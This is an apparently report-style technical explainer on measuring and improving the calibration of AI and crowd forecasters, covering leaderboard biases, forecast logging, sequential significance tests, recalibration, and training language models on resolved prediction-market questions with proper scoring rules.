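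### Ways to misread a live leaderboard

In a mix of rare events and toss-ups like Paleka and colleagues', the toss-ups dominate the average Brier score because they leave more room for improvement. Always forecasting the 5% base rate on the rare events gives an average score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so perfect foresight can lower the score by no more than that, compared with 0.25 on a toss-up. Live tests contain many lopsided questions. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Subtracting the market's error doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect forecaster can beat a well-calibrated price of 3% by only 0.03 on average. Scoring near-certain and uncertain questions separately would show where a forecaster's advantage lies.

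Questions that depend on one shared event give much less evidence than their number suggests. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters have an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Good Judgment gives both forecasts for four races that Democrats won:

| Race | Superforecasters, chance of Democratic win | Polymarket, chance of Democratic win |
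|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |

The superforecasters were more optimistic about the Democrat in all four, and these races account for about four-fifths of their total lead. They may have judged each state better or made one good guess about the national mood. If Republicans had done slightly better and won Iowa and Kansas, the lead would have almost disappeared. The scores also assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was undecided when Good Judgment published them. A Republican win there would raise them to 0.108 and 0.130, so one race could change either average by more than the gap between them.

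Large leaderboards also suffer from the winner's curse, in which the top entry is usually there partly through luck and tends to do worse next time. If all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament were equally good and made independent errors, the luckiest would still finish about 2.8 standard errors above the average, which would look highly significant if that bot were tested alone. The effect is smaller in practice because real bots often use the same models and make the same mistakes. A tester can avoid it by choosing the best entry on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as Metaculus does with its team. When Csaszar and colleagues retested the models on 26 other projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro was again among the strongest, but the correlation between the models' rankings in the two tests was only about 0.54.

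Most live results also cover only short periods. ForecastBench ranks new entries after 50 days, Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months, and the Kickstarter projects closed within weeks. The ranking of forecasters can change as the outcome approaches. In Prophet Arena, several leading models did better than the market when the outcome was far off, but the market was more accurate shortly before the outcome because traders reacted to news faster.

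Questions that can resolve early in only one direction distort live tests as well as back-tests. Imagine 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a true probability of 30%. After one year, perhaps five of the events have happened, so only those five questions have resolved, all as Yes. A forecaster that said 30% every time scores 0.49 on them, while one that said 90% scores 0.01. After ten years, when all 100 have resolved, 30 of them as Yes, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.57. As in a back-test, the remedy is to wait for the deadline before scoring the questions.

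Success on short-range questions also may not carry over to other subjects or to conditional questions. Alexander writes that people and AI systems with strong forecasting records have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one that autumn. One miss at 5% is weak evidence, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that these forecasters are less reliable on AI than on questions in general.

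## Tracking calibration as forecasts come due

A person or organization that regularly uses a forecaster is also running a live test, because some of its forecasts come due every week. To learn from them, the user has to store each forecast in a form that someone else could score, and avoid drawing firm conclusions from a few dozen results.

### What to record

| Entry | Why the operator needs it |
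|---|---|
| Question | Small changes in wording can change the answer. |
| Resolution rule | Without one, a person who already knows the outcome decides what the question meant. |
| Probability | Rounding 0.4% down to 0% makes the logarithmic score infinite if the event happens. |
| Time of the forecast | Later forecasts can draw on more news, and a fair comparison needs the market price at the same moment. |
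| Model version | Developers replace models, and each one has its own errors. |
| Prompt | A new prompt can change the probabilities as much as a new model can. |
| Sources seen | They show whether a miss came from poor evidence or poor judgment, and whether the forecaster had seen a market price. |
| Outcome | The date and the evidence for it let someone correct a wrong resolution later. |

The time a forecast was made matters most when forecasts from several systems appear side by side. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets AI forecasts beside those of experts. The company Mantic generated its forecasts on June 16, FutureSearch's date from July 7 to 27, and the experts could answer until July 27, so the experts had up to six more weeks of news than Mantic. The page also keeps annulled and resolved questions, so nobody can improve the record by quietly dropping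 some.

Outsiders may also want proof that nobody edited a forecast after it was made. *Foresight Arena* has each agent publish a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline, the agent reveals both, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches the published one. This doesn't stop someone from entering several agents and advertising only the best one.

The log should also include questions that yielded no usable probability. When Li and colleagues put 3,000 Polymarket questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got a usable probability for only 2,294. They warn that such failures aren't random, so a score based only on the answered questions may make the model look better or worse than it is.

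### Reliability curves and their margin of error

To draw a reliability curve, the operator sorts resolved forecasts into bins and plots the share of Yes outcomes in each bin against the average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If events forecast at 90% happen less often than that, and events forecast at 10% happen more often, the forecaster is overconfident.

Chance moves every point. If n unrelated events each have probability p, the standard error of the share that happens is

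√(p(1 − p) / n).

For 50 forecasts at 70%, the standard error of the share of events that happen is √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anything from 57% to 83% of those events happen. To estimate the share to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the operator needs 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05², or about 320 forecasts. At ten forecasts a month near 70%, that takes more than two and a half years.

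Here is an invented log of 300 forecasts:

| Forecast | Number | Yes outcomes | Share of Yes | Normal range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 13 | 14% | 4% to 16% |
| 30% | 60 | 21 | 35% | 18% to 42% |
| 50% | 50 | 24 | 48% | 36% to 64% |
| 70% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 57% to 83% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 82% to 98% |

Checking one bin at a time ignores much of the information in a log. Here, only the last bin falls outside its range, and only slightly. With five bins, one such miss isn't strong evidence of miscalibration. But the forecasts are too low in all the low bins and too high in the high bins, as they would be for an overconfident forecaster, and a test for this pattern across all 300 forecasts gives a p-value below 0.01.

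Chance also always pushes up the expected calibration error, because it averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction. Wang and colleagues compared models on 287 questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that spread that many forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an expected calibration error of about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's error of 0.058 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, but Claude Opus 5.5's error of 0.110 is too large for chance to explain.

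### How many forecasts it takes to show an edge

An operator may also want to know whether the forecaster beats the market. *Foresight Arena* works out how many questions that takes. Let b be the market price, p the forecast and x the outcome (1 or 0). The forecaster's advantage on one question is the difference between the two Brier scores:

d = (b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If the event's true probability is q, the variance of x is q(1 − q), so

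variance of d = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

A forecaster that copies the market price always scores the same as the market, so its record can't be used to judge its skill. Larger disagreements with the market give a forecaster more chance to show skill, but they also add more noise.

Suppose the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true average advantage α, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent questions is then

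n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / α².

*Foresight Arena* assumes that q is 50% and that the forecaster always differs from the market by 15 points. The formula then becomes n = 0.139/α², so halving the advantage α quadruples the number of questions n.

The assumption of a fixed 15-point gap matters a lot. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, its expected advantage on each question is (b − p)², which is 0.0225 for a gap of 15 points. A forecaster with that gap and an advantage of only 0.005 takes large risks for little gain. A calibrated forecaster with the same small advantage would stay within about 7 points of the price, with much less noisy results. For a calibrated forecaster, putting (b − p)² = α into the formula gives n = 6.18/α.

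| True advantage over the market | Questions needed, 15-point gap | Questions needed, calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | about 1,240 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | about 620 |
| 0.02 | 348 | about 310 |
| 0.05 | 56 | about 120 |

In the last row, the 15-point forecaster needs fewer questions because its advantage is larger than a calibrated forecaster with the same gap could have. It was right to disagree with the market but should have disagreed by more. Both columns assume that the questions are unrelated, which is rarely true in a real log.

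### What distorts a running record

As the last section showed, scoring a set of questions too soon gives misleading results when the questions can only resolve early as Yes. In a running log, this distortion never fully disappears, because the operator keeps adding questions. Suppose an operator logs 20 questions a month, each asking whether something with a true probability of 30% will happen within a year. If the events are spread evenly over the year, 53 questions will have resolved after 12 months, 39 of them as Yes. A perfect forecaster would have said 30% for every question, yet 74% of the resolved ones would be Yes. After two years, the figure would still be 38%.

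The remedy is again to wait for each question's deadline. Waiting a year for the first results is frustrating, so it helps to ask each question with several deadlines, such as three, six and twelve months.

A margin of error that treats related questions as independent is too small. If the 50 forecasts at 70% come in groups of five, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information as 23 independent forecasts, and the standard error rises from 6.5 to 9.6 points. The usual remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole groups, such as all questions about one election, instead of single questions.

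A second model may not provide independent evidence either. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between models' squared errors across questions. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, it averaged 0.62 for all pairs of models and 0.75 for pairs of Claude models. If two Claude models miss the same event, the operator learns little more than from one miss.

Incorrectly resolved questions pull the observed frequencies towards 50%. If 5% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, events with a true probability of 95% will seem to happen 90.5% of the time, so a calibrated forecaster will look overconfident.

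Wrongly recorded outcomes do the most damage to the logarithmic score. If every event in a set happens, a forecaster who gave each one a 99% chance has an average loss of 0.010, and one who gave each 99.9% has an average loss of 0.001. If 1% of the outcomes are wrongly recorded as No, the losses become 0.056 and 0.070, so the more accurate forecaster scores worse. With the same errors, the two nearly tie on the Brier score, at 0.0099 and 0.0100.

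An operator who rechecks only the forecaster's worst misses will find only the errors that hurt its score. A fair audit also rechecks a random sample of the successes.

A language model can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. If one run says 60%, another says 80%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. Averaging the forecasts always improves on the runs' average score, by exactly the variance between the runs. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single answer with the average of several. The Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.143 for Claude Sonnet 4 with three runs, and from 0.158 to 0.143 for the open model Qwen3-32B with ten. The operator should log every run and decide beforehand how to combine them, since anyone who picks a run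 after the outcome is known can choose the one that scored best.

A new model version starts a new track record and may forecast worse than the old version. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.017) on 1,501 questions that both models answered. Operators can avoid a gap in the record by running both versions on the same open questions for a while and comparing them question by question.

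### Tests for a record that someone checks every week

An ordinary significance test assumes that the operator fixes the number of questions in advance and tests once. Few people with a running log do this. If someone tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

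Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel solved this problem for probability forecasts in their 2022 paper *Valid Sequential Inference on Probability Forecast Performance*. Their method works like a series of bets against a claim, for example that the market is at least as accurate as the forecaster.

Suppose the operator starts with an imaginary $1, the forecast is 80% and the price is 60%. By the formula for d above, the forecaster gains 0.12 on the market if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. The operator multiplies the stake by

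1 + λ × d / 0.28,

where λ is the share of the stake at risk and 0.28 is the largest possible loss. With λ = 0.2, the stake grows by about 9% after a Yes and shrinks by 20% after a No. If the market really is at least as accurate, d is zero or negative on average, so the stake has no tendency to grow. A theorem in probability then limits the chance that it ever reaches $20 to 1 in 20. The operator can check the stake every day, and stop or carry on at will, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

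This freedom requires more questions. If the true probability is 80% on every such question, the stake takes roughly 140 questions to reach $20, while an ordinary test with a fixed number of questions would need about 100.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, by Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas, adds an estimate of how large the difference is. They construct a confidence interval for the average score difference so far, which the operator can update after each outcome. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average difference at that point. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, typically by half or more. Choe and Ramdas also test whether one forecaster is better on average, which is more useful than Henzi and Ziegel's test of whether the market is at least as good on every question. In Henzi and Ziegel's test, a forecaster that is better on sports and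 worse on everything else could make the stake grow. Choe and Ramdas tried their method on baseball and weather forecasts.

Both methods are simplest when each question resolves before the forecaster answers the next, but a log has dozens of questions open at once. One solution is to group the questions into batches, start each batch only after the previous one has resolved, and place a single bet on the batch's average score difference. This also accounts for related questions within a batch, but it makes the test slower.

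### Correcting the probabilities

Once a log shows a consistent error, the operator can correct later forecasts without changing the model. The most common method is Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt introduced in 1999 for another kind of model. It first converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and grow without limit towards 100%. It then stretches or shrinks them, shifts them, and converts the result back:

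corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b)).

The operator chooses a and b to give the best logarithmic score on resolved questions. If a is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. A negative b lowers every forecast. Dai and colleagues use a variant that replaces the log-odds with p itself.

For the invented log of 300 forecasts, the best values are about a = 0.70 and b = −0.15. A forecast of 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.70 and subtracting 0.15 gives 1.39, which is a probability of 80%. The same steps turn 70% into 61% and 10% into 16%.

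The correction would have improved the Brier score by only about 0.005 on those 300 questions, but real gains can be larger. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved tournament bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Platt scaling also corrected one model's calibration in Fezzi's cancer trial audit.

A small log is too small to estimate even this simple correction reliably. With 300 forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. With 50 similar forecasts, it would run from about 0.2 to 1.2, so the operator couldn't tell whether to shrink the forecasts or stretch them.

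Platt scaling also can't improve discrimination, because it keeps forecasts in the same order. Dai and colleagues fitted the correction on earlier questions and tested it on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table shows their results for Claude Sonnet 4 without search. AUC measures discrimination, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Brier score | AUC | Expected calibration error |
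|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated probability | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Average of three runs | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.100 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.724 | 0.038 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |

Isotonic regression replaces the smooth formula with a step function that never decreases. It can correct errors of any shape but needs more data to do so reliably.

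Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model with 1 billion parameters. It takes the question as input along with the first forecast, so it can correct a 70% on one subject differently from a 70% on another, which is how it can improve the AUC. Its output is a spread of possible probabilities, built from five curves called Beta distributions. The average of the spread is the corrected forecast, and the width shows the calibrator's uncertainty.

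The calibrator can't learn how wide the spread should be from outcomes alone. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) distributions both have an average of 60%, so they score the same whatever happens, but the first has a standard deviation of 7 points and the second has one of 20. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. Metaculus publishes the distribution of its users' forecasts, but for Polymarket they had to use the movement of the price over time, which measures something rather different from disagreement between people.

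Forecasts given a wider spread had larger errors on average, while the models' own statements of confidence were a poor guide to error. The forecasts themselves improved only modestly. The calibrator's Brier score was 0.004 better than Platt scaling's, and the gap in calibration error, 0.027 against 0.034, could be due to chance.

All these corrections rely on future errors resembling past ones. Dai and colleagues tested this by applying corrections fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. For Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling worsened the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251 and the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. Isotonic regression did almost as badly. This is probably because Yes answers were more common on Kalshi, so corrections fitted to lower the probabilities lowered them too far. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still helped, with a Brier score of 0.228 and a calibration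 error of 0.059, though always forecasting 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

Correcting a forecaster that is already well calibrated can make its calibration worse. When Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a model that other researchers had trained for forecasting, its calibration error rose from 0.046 to 0.061.

The operator should therefore log both the original and the corrected probability, and refit the correction whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes. The operator can also use the betting method to detect problems between fits. If the original forecast is 90% and the corrected one 80%, the operator multiplies the imaginary stake by 0.9/0.8 after a Yes and by 0.1/0.2 after a No. As long as the corrected probabilities are right, the stake does not tend to grow. If it reaches $20, the correction has probably stopped working.

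### What 3,000 Polymarket questions show about subjects

A single calibration figure can hide large differences between subjects. In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 that Polymarket had settled, and sorted them into nine categories. On the roughly 1,500 that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, always forecasting the overall share of Yes outcomes would have scored 0.216 (lower is better). The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the base-rate forecast.

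The table gives the Brier scores by category, leaving out entertainment and finance, which had only 14 questions each.

| Category | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.171 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.143 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.192 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.179 |
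| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.216 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.225 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a question's subject affects the score far more than the choice of Claude model does. That is true of these scores, but this doesn't mean the models are better at forecasting the weather than sports. If 15% of the weather questions had resolved as Yes, someone who said 15% every time would have scored 0.1275, about as well as the Claude models. Li and colleagues split the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty only for Opus on all subjects together. An operator who compares subjects needs that split, or at least the base rate, for each one.

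Small categories also exaggerate the differences. Opus 4.6 looks terrible at geopolitics and Opus 4.1 looks excellent, but the category has only 34 questions, so a single miss at 95% confidence adds 0.027 to the average.

Leakage also affected the later questions for at least one model. Li and colleagues used June 30, 2025 as the boundary for every model, but Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026. Relative performance on prominent questions also changed between the two periods. Before 2025, all four Claude models did at least as well on the most heavily traded third of questions as on the least traded third, but from mid-2025 onwards they did worse on the most traded third. The models may have remembered famous outcomes, and a log that gradually fills with more prominent questions could show a decline for the same reason.

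These scores also come from older models without search. Alexander estimates that general models are now only about six months behind the specialized systems that match top human forecasters.

### How well calibrated crowds are

The operator can compare a reliability curve with crowd forecasts. The largest study of crowd calibration was published in *PNAS* in October 2026, after a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts span ten years and twelve subjects, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead.

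The crowds were very well calibrated overall. According to the paper's summary, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, on each platform and in many subjects. A Russian-language news report, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), adds that prices were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because traders got better at discrimination, which means telling apart what would happen and what wouldn't. A forecaster that is well calibrated months ahead has therefore only matched what crowds do routinely, so it is more interesting to compare its discrimination with theirs.

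The overall result also pools subjects with errors in opposite directions, so some of the errors cancel out. The crowds gave too high a probability to events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low a probability to events involving elections. Chance is also harder to rule out than a total of a million forecasts suggests, because many contracts concern the same elections or wars, which makes the number of independent events much smaller.

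Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar structure in 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, four factors explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration: the time left until the outcome, the subject, the combination of the two, and the size of the trades. An operator checking whether a forecaster's 70% is as reliable as a market's should therefore compare them on the same subject and with the same time left until the outcome.

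## Retraining forecasters on resolved questions

Recalibration corrects a forecaster's probabilities without changing the model. Developers can also use resolved questions to retrain the model through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that led to good forecasts. The retrained model can then forecast new questions, and developers can use those outcomes in the next round of training.

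### One turn of the loop

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps most clearly. The team works at Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose software generates training questions.

1. Freeze a collection of dated news at a past date, and have a language model write yes-or-no questions about later events using only that news.
2. Give the forecaster a question and news from before the as-of date, and hide everything later.
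3. Have it reason about the question four times and state a probability each time.
4. Have another model read later news and settle the question without seeing the forecasts. Discard questions it can't settle confidently.
5. Score each forecast with the logarithmic score, which serves as the reward.
6. Adjust the forecaster's weights so that reasoning that scored above the average of the four becomes more likely, and reasoning that scored below it becomes less likely.
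7. Test the forecaster on questions with later as-of dates.

Suppose the four forecasts are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their logarithmic scores are −1.20, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.22, which average −0.66. The 80% forecast scores 0.43 above the average and the 30% forecast scores 0.55 below it. Training favours the reasoning behind the 80% forecast and discourages the reasoning behind the 30% forecast, in proportion to these differences. Because each score is compared with the average for the same question, a hard question doesn't count against all four forecasts. This algorithm is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers also use to train models on mathematics.

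A single real-world outcome can reward the worse forecast, whereas in mathematics the better answer is always rewarded. If an event had only a 30% chance and happened anyway, the update would favour a forecast of 80% over one of 30%. Such errors cancel out only over many questions.

Turtel and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with as-of dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 generated questions and 293 from Metaculus, all with as-of dates from February 2025 onwards.

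| Forecaster | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The trained model beat a model seven times its size, but the untrained model was a weak baseline. It was badly calibrated and barely better than always forecasting 50%, and the comparison doesn't include an untrained model with recalibrated probabilities.

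### Rewards that encourage exaggeration

Two earlier studies from the same company show how easily a training method can undermine a reward for honest probabilities. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two small models answer each of about 9,400 resolved Polymarket questions twice. They then used direct preference optimization to train each model to prefer whichever of its two forecasts was closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, the Brier score of Microsoft's Phi-4 improved from 0.221 to 0.200, and that of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.212 to 0.197. The much larger GPT-4o scored 0.196.

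They also trained copies on the same material with the preferences assigned at random. These copies scored 0.214 and 0.212, so reading recent news during training explains at most a third of the gain.

Preferring whichever forecast is closer to the outcome ignores how much closer it is. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 100% beats one of 70% every time the event happens, so it wins 70% of the comparisons. Like scoring by absolute error, this encourages exaggerated forecasts. The DeepSeek model's results fit that explanation. After training, the share of its forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, while the share above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%.

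In a follow-up, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score as the reward, so that the size of an error counts. But standard GRPO takes the difference between each forecast's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group, which removes the effect of size. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the group contains one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores better on average. After the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 100% forecast is the better one nine times in ten, so training favours it.

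The model trained with standard GRPO put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 8%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for this, which reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Their best forecaster used a related algorithm, ReMax, which also avoids the division. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, and combined seven of its forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. In a simulation, betting one share on every question would have earned $52 on a total stake of $433. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, so the model's forecasts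 on those questions seem to have contained information that the market price didn't, even though the market was more accurate overall.

### Open-ended questions from the news

A yes-or-no question gives weak feedback because a model with poor reasoning often gets the right answer by luck. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore trained on questions with many possible answers, such as which politician would become Ukraine's next prime minister in July 2025. Language models wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and filtered them to 52,183. The researchers used these and 2,000 Metaculus questions to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

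The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is correct. A version of the Brier score gives the model 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting q = p, which gives p². A guess with a 10% chance then scores only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the 10% guess to 0.11. The best q stays the same because the extra point doesn't depend on it. With this change, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

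OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size, on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025. But gpt-oss-120b was clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Forecasting skill seems to transfer poorly between question formats. In a smaller experiment, training only on open-ended questions raised accuracy on them from 19.3% to 22.4% but didn't help on Metaculus. Training only on yes-or-no questions helped on Metaculus but helped little on open-ended questions.

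### Training the search as well

In these studies the researchers gathered the news beforehand, so the models never learned to look for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model search the web during training on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with the market price hidden. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, ahead of four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256.

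The trained model's lead of 0.002 is far too small to mean much on 265 questions. All five models did worse than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25, and the market price scored about 0.19. Training had clearer effects on other measures. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it gave a usable forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%.

The search tools may explain some of the poor scores. In a transcript that Afifi and colleagues published, the trained model had to forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran that month. It searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions and got one article, from August 2024. The leak filter rejected the pages the model tried to open.

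In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed resolved Polymarket events at several dates each, using a frozen news archive. They recorded a large Qwen model researching 1,028 events from August 2025 to February 2026, and trained a smaller one to imitate it. On 230 later events, training improved the smaller model's Brier score from 0.924 to 0.749 on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2 (95% confidence interval for the change, 0.139 to 0.214). Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, and the market scored 0.498. On yes-or-no questions, the trained model scored 0.539, worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

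The smaller model also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast after training, up from 1.4. It may mainly have learned to do more research, because it was imitating a stronger model and got no reward for its own forecasts.

### Learning from outcomes without retraining

An agent can also learn from outcomes by keeping notes, with no change to its weights. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents forecast the answers to 330 open-ended questions, could revise their forecasts every day, and saw the outcomes as questions resolved.

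The best agent, GPT-5.5, ended with 24.8% of its top answers correct. Without new articles during the replay, it reached only 17.9%, so it was using the news. But it got 31.2% when it answered each question afresh one day before resolution, so revising old forecasts worked worse than starting again with the same information.

Agents struggled to recover from bad early forecasts. Goel and colleagues gave five agents the same poor starting forecasts, taken from the weakest agent. The agents could see these forecasts losing points as questions resolved. After three months, none had brought its score back up to zero, the score for making no forecasts, though some had scored well above zero when they started from their own forecasts. Agents also came to treat lessons in their notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. Still, the three models tested without notes did worse,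 so keeping notes helped overall.

### Why the choice of reward matters

Any proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five of these rules as training rewards to see whether the choice matters. They generated 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions and held out 965, of which 28.5% resolved as Yes. They trained each version of the model for 200 steps on the same questions with the same settings, changing only the reward.

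The rules differ in how heavily they penalize errors on different parts of the probability scale. Let q be the true probability and p the forecast. If p rises slightly, the expected loss changes at the rate

(p − q) × w(p),

where w(p) is a positive weight that depends on the rule. The rate is zero only when p equals q, so all five rules have the same best forecast. Away from it, the weight determines how strongly training pushes the forecast back.

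| Rule | Weight w(p) | Where an error costs most |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | Equal everywhere |
| Logarithmic | 1 / (p(1 − p)) | Near 0% and 100% |
| Spherical | 1 / (p² + (1 − p)²)^1.5 | Near 50%, but only mildly |
| Beta(2,8) | 72p(1 − p)⁷ | Around 12% |
| Beta(8,8) | proportional to p⁷(1 − p)⁷ | Near 50%, very strongly |

With unlimited data, training and ability, a model would reach the same forecasts under every proper scoring rule. A real model gets a limited number of updates, and a change that improves its forecasts on some questions makes others worse, so the weight the rule gives each probability determines which errors training reduces. Under Beta(8,8), the weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of the weight at 50%, so moving a forecast from 15% to 5% barely improves the model's score. This is a serious weakness when most questions resolve as No.

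| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Average length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, and Beta(8,8) helped calibration least, as expected from its weights. In these runs, the Brier reward produced the best discrimination (AUC) and the logarithmic reward the best calibration. But when Turtel and colleagues trained three more models with each of these two rewards, changing only the random seed, the average AUC was 0.7395 for both. The logarithmic reward had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. It also still had better calibration on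 average, at 0.043 against 0.066, but the worst of its three runs was worse calibrated than the best run with the Brier reward.

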